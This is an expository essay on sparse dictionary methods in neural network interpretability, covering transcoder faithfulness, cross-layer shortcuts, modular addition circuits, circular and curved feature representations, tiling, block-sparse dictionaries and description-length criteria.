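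To detect these features automatically, Olah measured how far each feature's output on p pointed along p, subtracted the output's largest value in the first three positions, and counted negative results as zero. A datapoint feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative.

### Comparing how outputs respond to small changes

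The network and the transcoder give the same output on p, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the second output, while the datapoint feature lowers all three by 0.1. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's has ones in all nine entries. The sum of the squared differences is therefore 6.

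Olah added this difference to the training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. Comparing the full tables would take a lot of computation, so he multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. The datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder could still match the Jacobian spuriously by learning barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian a lot but add little to an L1 penalty. A perfect match might not be desirable either. If a network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are only side effects of superposition.

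Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the same comparison in a real model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that of the layer it was trained to copy. Nearly all of this similarity came from features whose input and output weights closely matched those of a single neuron. The remaining features together reached only about 0.05. In most of the settings tested, most of the features that reappeared when training restarted from different random weights also matched single neurons.

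Some of the other features were still meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect two-word phrases. In 76% of cases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the best neuron. A transcoder can therefore find real patterns in text even when there is little evidence that the layer computes with them. However, the test for such computation covers only small changes to the layer's input, and superposition makes a low score hard to interpret.

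### Networks that memorise

Sometimes the network itself has datapoint features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained a small network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and recover them. Each feature was active on about one input in a thousand, so a typical input had about ten active features.

When the training set was small, the network spaced the activation vectors for its training examples evenly around a circle, while the directions of the 10,000 features formed no clear pattern. It could do this because only one example is present at a time, so the examples can't interfere with one another as features can. A dictionary with one feature per training example would be faithful to this network. With a large training set, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

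The researchers followed the change by measuring how much of the two-dimensional space each example had to itself:

D = ‖h‖² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

Here h is the example's activation vector, ĥ is h scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the activation vectors hⱼ of all the examples. If T examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each has D = 2/T, or 0.02 for 100 examples. The paper also calculates D for features. With small training sets, the examples had the values expected for a circle and the features had low values. With large training sets, five features had high values. At sizes in between, the error on new inputs rose and then fell as the training set grew, a pattern known as double descent.

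Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment in a comment published with Henighan and colleagues' paper. He found that networks switched to representing features once the training set contained each feature about ten times. He also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network gave that example its own direction alongside four of the usual five features. Repetition can therefore produce a datapoint feature in the network as well as in a transcoder.

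Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) later corrected part of this account. Some of the confusing behaviour at intermediate sizes arose because training had failed to find the best solution. With better training, memorising gave the lowest training loss for training sets of up to about 500,000 examples. Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the network gradually moved from memorising single examples to memorising clusters of similar ones. A network itself can therefore be partway between having one feature per input and having features shared across inputs.

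### Telling the two cases apart

To test whether a transcoder's datapoint feature reflects one in the network, we can train a second transcoder on the same data without the repeats and measure its error on the repeated input. In the absolute-value example, the ordinary features would still give the right answer for p, so nothing suggests that the network treats p specially. If the network had instead memorised an unusual answer for p, such as 5 in each of the first three positions, the ordinary features would get p wrong. The datapoint feature's disappearance alone wouldn't show that the network lacks one, because a genuine one would also be harder to learn once its input became rare.

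This test fails if the network has memorised an input but gives the same answer as its general rule would. Small changes to the input can still distinguish memorisation from the rule. If lowering x₂ also lowers the first and third outputs, the network is probably responding to p as a whole, and Jacobian matching should keep the datapoint feature.

Many cases are less clear. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that together make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely. Goodfire trained sparse features to reproduce the outputs of GPT-2's layers. One feature contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and it made end years between about 1710 and 1730 more likely. This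 could be one of many narrow features that together describe a general rule.

Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. If many narrow features accurately describe a general mechanism, they only make it harder to understand. But if the network never treats those years separately, a diagram that shows it choosing between narrow cases would be wrong about the mechanism.

### Shortcuts across layers

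Training a transcoder on every layer limits how far the transcoders can depart from the network's own mechanism, because each one has to reproduce its layer's output. Olah points out that sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This is useful when several layers strengthen the same feature, since one cross-layer feature can replace many near-copies.

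The same freedom also allows it to skip steps, as Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They built a two-layer network that tests whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. True is 1 and false is −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

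g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network therefore compares the values within each pair, and then combines the results.

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. When each layer had its own transcoder, the second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote directly to the final output. The resulting diagram leaves out the second step, even though the network fails without the neuron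 that performs it.

Sparsity favours a lookup table because each input activates at most one feature. For example, the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. We can build a similar feature for any input, but 12 are enough because all five neurons output zero on the remaining four. The table below gives the average number of active features.

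| Description | First layer | Second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| One feature per input, separate transcoders | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One feature per input, cross-layer transcoder | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The sparsest of the three descriptions has one feature per input and skips the second step. Lange and colleagues rescaled the outputs before training, so these counts don't apply exactly to their eight features, but the incentive is similar.

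In general, an active feature can write to more layers with almost no extra sparsity penalty. A TopK transcoder counts only how many features are active. Other versions also penalise the size of a feature's output weights, but they usually measure the combined length of the weights for all layers. Writing equally strongly to nine layers then incurs √9 = 3 times the penalty of writing to one, while nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results, which would remove this advantage. A commenter on an online version of the paper had tried something similar on the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

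### Evidence from language models

In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, they traced how much each layer's features contributed to the model's top prediction. Almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder, whereas it was spread fairly evenly across layers with separate transcoders.

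The strong concentration of active features in GPT-2's first layer is not universal, although the pressure to use early features may well be. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B divide 360 active features per token among 36 layers. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, generally received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, while the last layer received only 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8 even though its output is easy to reconstruct, which fits the idea that early features are especially useful because they can write to all later layers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations likewise reported on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, that the number of active features generally rises through a model before dropping sharply in the last few layers.

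Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in cross-layer transcoders for two models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers actually build together would also not resemble any single neuron, so this result doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the case that cross-layer transcoders were designed for.

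The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard text found in many software projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Using separate transcoders, Lange and colleagues found that features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs combined to produce this prediction. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and none of 20 control texts. Weakening them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features. Most of its diagram ran straight from the licence's individual words to the answer, as if the model had memorised the text.

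The experiments suggest that the general verb features are real, but they don't show that the cross-layer diagram is wrong about this sentence. As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the separate transcoders could be showing intermediate steps that the model doesn't take.

Common measures of quality don't show whether sparsity pressure has replaced the network's own mechanism. Zhuo and colleagues score transcoders partly by how much of the influence on a prediction passes through features rather than unexplained error. This can show that a diagram is incomplete, but the lookup table in the Boolean example would score perfectly on this measure because it leaves no error.

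### Whether unusual inputs can settle it

One commenter suggested testing the Boolean network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The case against the cross-layer transcoder would be stronger if it gave very different answers from the network on those inputs and the separate transcoders didn't. The commenter thinks faithfulness is about whether an explanation still works on unfamiliar inputs.

The lookup table with 12 features shows how this could work. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, so it outputs "true" even though c and d are equal. None of the 12 features is active, so the table outputs "false". A transcoder that had learned the network's two steps would make the same mistake as the network.

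One of the paper's authors found the suggestion interesting but didn't think such a test would be enough. Two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly even though one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

Different answers would prove that the mechanisms differ, but they could also differ when the answers are identical. An explanation that matches the model on a wide range of inputs may be enough to predict its behaviour. But to change the model, or to check whether it works through the intermediate steps of a calculation, we need to know which steps it uses.

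Interventions inside the network can distinguish methods that give the same answers. Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection through which a later layer reads an earlier layer's result. The behaviour should survive if the two layers only strengthen the same feature, but it should break, as it does in the Boolean network, if the later layer needs the earlier layer's result. The cut is easy in the Boolean network because every variable has its own dimension. In a language model with superposition, it would be hard to remove one variable without disturbing others.

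## Numbers and cycles: concepts that are active on every input

In the absolute-value and Boolean networks, the true mechanism was fairly sparse, and the sparsity penalty did harm by favoring even sparser solutions. Addition on a cycle is a harder test because the variables that explain the computation are active on every input.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock does this at 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Researchers often train small networks on this task because they can run every possible input and inspect every weight.

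With one feature per number, each input number has an L0 of 1. But the features for 50 and 80 don't indicate that their sum mod 113 is 17, so a later layer needs a table with an entry for each of the 113² = 12,769 pairs. Ignoring the order of the two numbers shortens the table to 6,441 entries, but it still doesn't give a rule for computing the sum.

Trained networks place the numbers around circles instead. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. Two trigonometric identities then give the position of the sum:

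cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For k = 1, the number 50 is at an angle of 159.3° and 80 is at 254.9°. The cosine of the sum of these angles is (−0.9354)(−0.2611) − (0.3536)(−0.9653) = 0.5855, which is also the cosine for 17. The same rule works for all 12,769 pairs, and wrapping at 113 needs no extra step because a full turn returns to the same point.

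The network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. On this circle, 18 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose it. A second circle with k = 20 puts 17 and 18 about 64 degrees apart. If we add the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.87.

A few circles are enough. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that m random frequencies separate the right answer from all the others with probability at least ρ if

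m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus and δ is the required gap, as a share of the highest possible score. For n = 113, an even chance of a 10% gap requires four frequencies. A modulus ten times as large requires only six. An earlier study that McCracken and colleagues cite found three to eight frequencies in a trained network.

Four circles need eight numbers, a sine and a cosine for each. The cosines are never zero, because 113 is odd, and the sines are zero only for the number 0. An SAE with non-negative coefficients would need 16 directions, two for each sine or cosine, and eight would be active for every number except 0. Its L0 would therefore be 8, compared with 1 for a lookup table with one feature per number. If each circle has radius 1, L1 averages about 5.1 with sines and cosines and is 2 with the lookup table. Both measures are lower for the lookup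 table, even though the sines and cosines are what explain the sum.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities multiply one input by another. A layer of ReLU neurons can't do this directly, but ordinary attention, the step that moves information between tokens, can. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the one with ordinary attention added angles in the way just described, which they called the clock algorithm. In the other, whose attention could only average its inputs, they found what they called the pizza algorithm.

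The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The line is at half the angle of the sum. The ReLU neurons double this angle, and the final score is

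|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, causes trouble when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Several circles can compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

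Zhong and colleagues established that the neurons double the angle by checking all the inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how. Write θ for w(a + b), and leave out the factor for distance from the centre. The neurons approximate this integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − wc), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron has its own phase φ. Its input weights make it compute ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)), and its output weight for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The product of the two is the height of the curve at that phase. The sizes of the neuron's weights set a width, so each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and the sum over all neurons is roughly the area under the curve.

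For example, if θ is 60 degrees and c is 0, the integral is ⅔ cos 60° = 0.333. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases give 0.288, and 16 give 0.332. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the phases for one frequency were about three degrees apart on average, and the output phases were almost exactly twice the input phases. They found the same structure in 150 other transformers. They also used the integral to prove limits on the neurons' error without running the network on every pair of numbers.

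### What an SAE could find in a pizza network

Jason Gross, a co-author of this analysis, has asked what an SAE could find in such a network, even in theory. The frequencies, the order of the neurons and two scale factors explain nearly all of the arrangement of the activations, so there is no long list of concepts for a dictionary to recover.

An SAE could still divide each circle into short arcs and learn a feature for each arc, such as "the sum is near 17 on this circle". These features would be sparse and would predict the output well, but they would look like separate detectors, each with its own effect on the answer. The integral that explains them all would not appear anywhere in the decomposition.

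There is also a more basic difficulty. At a fixed distance from the centre, a neuron's output is

ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½ cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u + smaller terms

where u = θ/2 + φ. The term in cos u accounts for 84% of the variation and the term in cos 2u for 15%. When the phases are evenly spaced, the output weights cancel the cos u term and read only the cos 2u term, which contains the doubled angle. An SAE trained to reconstruct these neurons therefore gains most from describing something that the next step ignores. This is a concrete case of Chughtai and Bushnaq's distinction between features of the activations and features of the model.

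In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed by experiment that the ignored part matters little. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, which give the same output for x and −x, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³, which reverse sign with their input. He and colleagues describe the neurons as voting. Each neuron's output favours the right answer but includes an error that depends on its phase, and the errors cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

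### One family of solutions

More recent work suggests that the clock and pizza networks are more alike than they first seemed. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouping the neurons by frequency and looking at each group's inputs together. In both kinds of network, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the filled disc of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a separate angle for each number.

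Zhong and colleagues found that their two networks' scores depended to different degrees on the distance between the inputs, but the networks seem to start from the same representation.

McCracken and colleagues offer a more abstract account that covers all the known solutions, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders for small moduli can determine a larger number. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar with approximate groups. For each frequency, a neuron is active on numbers that are near one another on the circle for that frequency. If the answer is 17, its nearest neighbours are 16 and 18 on the circle with k = 1, and 0 and 34 on the circle with k = 20, so only 17 is at the centre of both groups.

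This is like identifying a four-digit number from its digits. Each feature covers a group of numbers, and the answer is where the groups overlap. But these groups are large and have no sharp boundaries, so nearly every feature carries some information about every number. All these studies concern small networks trained on one task, whereas a language model uses most of its activations for other things.

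### Weekdays and months

Language models also place some concepts on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A location feature could split into latitude and longitude, which could be independent, and a dog breed feature could split into one feature per breed, because a dog usually has only one. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other; for example, if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0.

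Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find these features. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but then both are usually active, so a sparsity penalty favours many directions that each cover a small part of the circle. Directions for neighbouring parts are similar, so they grouped SAE features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week in order around a circle, and others contained the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

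To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B was right on 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts, and Llama 3 8B on 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer changed with the position's angle.

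Intervening on the circle they found through the SAE also changed the model's answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, this was somewhat less effective than using a circle fitted directly to the weekday prompts. Two layers earlier, however, the SAE's circle still changed the answer, while the fitted one had almost no effect. A sparse dictionary can therefore lead researchers to a variable that the model uses, even when no single feature in the dictionary is that variable.

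A circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

Weekdays differ from modular addition because most text doesn't mention a weekday, so the circle as a whole is rarely active. Its two coordinates are dense only when a weekday is present.

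### How a language model tracks the length of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

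A crosscoder with 10 million features had ten that tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose. At most counts, two were active at once. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features gave nearly the same curve, with slight bends near the feature directions, so the features and the curve describe the same representation.

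A curve suits this task better than a straight line or 150 separate directions because it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using only a few dimensions. On a line, the model would need very large activations to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and 150 perpendicular directions would use up far too much of the layer.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. An attention head, one of the components that pass information between tokens, rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, their product would keep growing as the count rose, with no peak near the end of the line. Several heads use different rotations, because one alone would give similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

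Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space for the count harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions. Replacing the count's position on the curve with another count's position changed where the model broke the line.

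This study supports using sparse features as a first step, but it also shows that they can complicate the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model tracked line width separately from the current count. The sparse features revealed this. But explaining the comparison feature by feature requires many pairs of ranges. If ten features covered the count and ten covered the width, there would be up to 100 pairs, compared with one rotation for each head. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

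Understanding the features also took work. The researchers saw dozens related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring them on specially wrapped text. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a replication in open models, likewise found SAE features that each covered a range of positions, and that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

### Tiling a curve with narrow features

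Using many narrow features to cover a continuous variable is called tiling. An SAE can gain from it even when two dimensions would be enough. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and n feature directions are evenly spaced around the same circle. The two nearest directions can reconstruct any point perfectly, and the average L1 is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Features | Active at once | Density of each | Average L1 |
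|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.083 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.0003 |

L0 stays at 2, but L1 keeps falling because the point gets closer to one of the directions. Real SAEs can't set their coefficients quite this well. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. More features still lowered the loss slightly, and each feature covered a shorter arc.

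Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE and found that reconstructing the curves for concepts such as years, weekdays and temperatures took many more features than the number of dimensions each curve occupied. Some features covered separate parts of a curve and others overlapped, an arrangement they call dilution. Most SAEs represented years with some features for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. An SAE can therefore split even a continuous variable into factored features.

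Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. On an even circle, turning all the feature directions by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so two SAEs can learn equally good features that don't match.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reassemble the curves by finding features that belong together. Grouping features with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly in their tests. They got better results by measuring which features were active together more or less often than expected, after allowing for how common each feature was and for indirect links through other features. Features that cover separate parts of a curve are hardly ever active together, so being active together much less often than expected can also show that features belong to the same curve. This method recovered the known groups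 for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain scientific measurements are. Bhalla and colleagues regard it as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

### How larger dictionaries spend their capacity

If more features always describe a common curve a little better, a growing dictionary might keep adding features to that curve and never learn rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues modeled this risk. They rank concepts from most to least common and assume that the i-th occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). When a concept with n features assigned to it occurs, the loss is proportional to n^−β. A larger α means frequency falls faster down the ranking, and a smaller β means extra features keep helping for longer.

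In the best allocation, one more feature would be equally useful for every concept. Each concept then gets a number of features proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1+β). A concept that is 100 times as common as another gets 10 times as many features if β is 1, and about 80 times as many if β is 0.05.

There are two cases for a dictionary with N features:

- **If α is less than β**, the number of concepts it finds grows in proportion to N.
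- **If β is less than α**, the number grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts.

A single curve can cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common concept was a curve and all the others were on or off, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension. A likely reason is that a narrow feature depends on a threshold, and the angle it covers changes with distance. If a feature turns on when the activation vector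 extends more than 0.9 along its direction, it covers 26 degrees on either side at distance 1 and 63 degrees at distance 2, and it never turns on at distance 0.5. In the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found, the distance from the centre does vary.

Extreme tiling would also leave many features with almost identical directions. Michaud and colleagues saw few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs, although they were more common in SAEs for Inception v1, where they might be duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the features in each covered very similar ranges of the character count. They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the first range begins, whereas a circle has no such starting point. However, larger dictionaries split some of these features by line width. The evidence so far suggests that SAEs often use more features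 than a curve needs, but not that features for curves make up most of a large dictionary.

### Sparse between groups, dense within them

Tiling happens because an SAE's penalty treats every direction separately. Block-sparse dictionaries put directions into groups, called blocks, and apply the sparsity limit to the blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from Goodfire, write each activation vector as

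a(x) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(x) fᵢⱼ

where i is the block and j is the direction within it. The strength of a block is the length of its list of coefficients, √(Σⱼ cᵢⱼ²). The simplest version keeps the K strongest blocks on each input and sets the rest to zero. Inside an active block, all the coefficients can be non-zero, and they can be negative.

A weekday circle then needs one block with two directions. The block's coefficients are the cosine and sine of an angle, so its strength is 1 at every point on the circle, and splitting the circle into arcs would gain nothing. The strength measures how strongly a weekday is present, and the angle shows which day it is.

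The other two versions use the same idea. One makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses them for both the encoder and the decoder. The other replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their strengths, which shrinks a block without changing its direction. For example, a block with coefficients 3 and 4 has strength 5, and reducing the strength to 4 gives 2.4 and 3.2, in the same direction. An ordinary L1 penalty would instead subtract the same amount from each coefficient. Subtracting 1 would give 2 and 3, which turns the point by about three degrees. On a weekday circle, this can shift the day slightly as well as weaken the feature.

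Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and tori, a few at a time. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the shape's variation that block reconstructed. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99, and an SAE scored 0.53. The test favours the method because the data were built the way the method assumes. It shows that block-sparse dictionaries can separate overlapping shapes when the data contain them, and that SAEs may fail to separate them even in such data.

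Inception v1 is a better test because researchers already knew a lot about how it detects curves. Its individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active at every angle, and the points for all the angles formed a closed loop. Most of the block's variation followed three periodic patterns, which repeated once, twice and three times per full turn. The first accounted for 59% of the variation. The second explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This response fits a single representation that those neurons all read from, although it had previously looked like a special property of the neurons themselves.

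In DINOv3, a more recent image model, the average block used about three dimensions, even when it had room for 16. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in this model have two to four dimensions. But the number of dimensions alone doesn't establish this, because a block could contain several separate features that occur together. By the standard of Engels and colleagues, such a block would be reducible. Some blocks do seem to hold a single varying concept. For example, in images of 12 objects under a moving light, one block's strength followed the scene's brightness.

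Blocks would not help much with the modular addition networks. Every circle in these networks is active on every input, so a limit on the number of active blocks would either have no effect or discard a circle that the network needs. Fel, Kowal and Byun also say in their post about the method, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block sparsity is unlikely to suit every kind of model.

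Researchers must still choose how many directions to put in each block. They can't choose by reconstruction error, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to describe DINOv3's activations to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest bits, and they needed fewer than single directions did at every dictionary size tested.

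## Choosing a decomposition by description length

Fel and colleagues counted bits to choose a block size, but the same idea can also be used to choose a point on the range from shared concepts to one feature per input. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose counting bits instead of active features. To send someone a set of activation vectors, a sender could transmit the dictionary once and then list each vector's active features and their strengths. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Among SAEs that reconstruct the vectors to within a fixed error, they choose the one with the shortest description and call it an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle in statistics.

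For one activation vector, the number of bits is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

D is the number of features in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits are enough to identify one of them, and B is the number of bits used to record its strength. Lowering L0 leaves fewer features to record, but keeping the same accuracy usually takes a larger dictionary, which increases the number of bits needed to identify each feature.

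Unlike L0, this formula counts the information in a coefficient. In the four-digit example, both decompositions take log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. With one feature per number, all of those bits are used to identify the active feature, while with the magnitude feature they are all used to specify its coefficient.

### Three codes for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared an SAE for GPT-2 with the two extremes, using 7 bits for each feature's strength. The dense code sends all 768 numbers in the activation vector, so it doesn't need to specify which features are active. The one-per-input code has a feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

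| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published | Bits per token, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Trained SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| One per input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last row contains a mistake. A reader of an online version of the paper pointed out that naming one sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The researchers replied that they had multiplied this by 7 to allow for the strength, and the paper still gives 13,993. But the formula adds the bits for the strength, which gives 2,006. They also replied that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE uses. That is true, but the one-per-input code is then only 1.4 times as long as the SAE's, rather than ten times, and the dense code becomes the longest of the three. The comparison also favours the SAE because it explains only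 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

Even the corrected figure depends on having a name for every possible sequence. There are about 10⁶⁰² of these, and almost none ever occur. If the dictionary instead has one feature for each token in a dataset of a billion tokens, a name takes 30 bits and the whole code takes about 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE uses.

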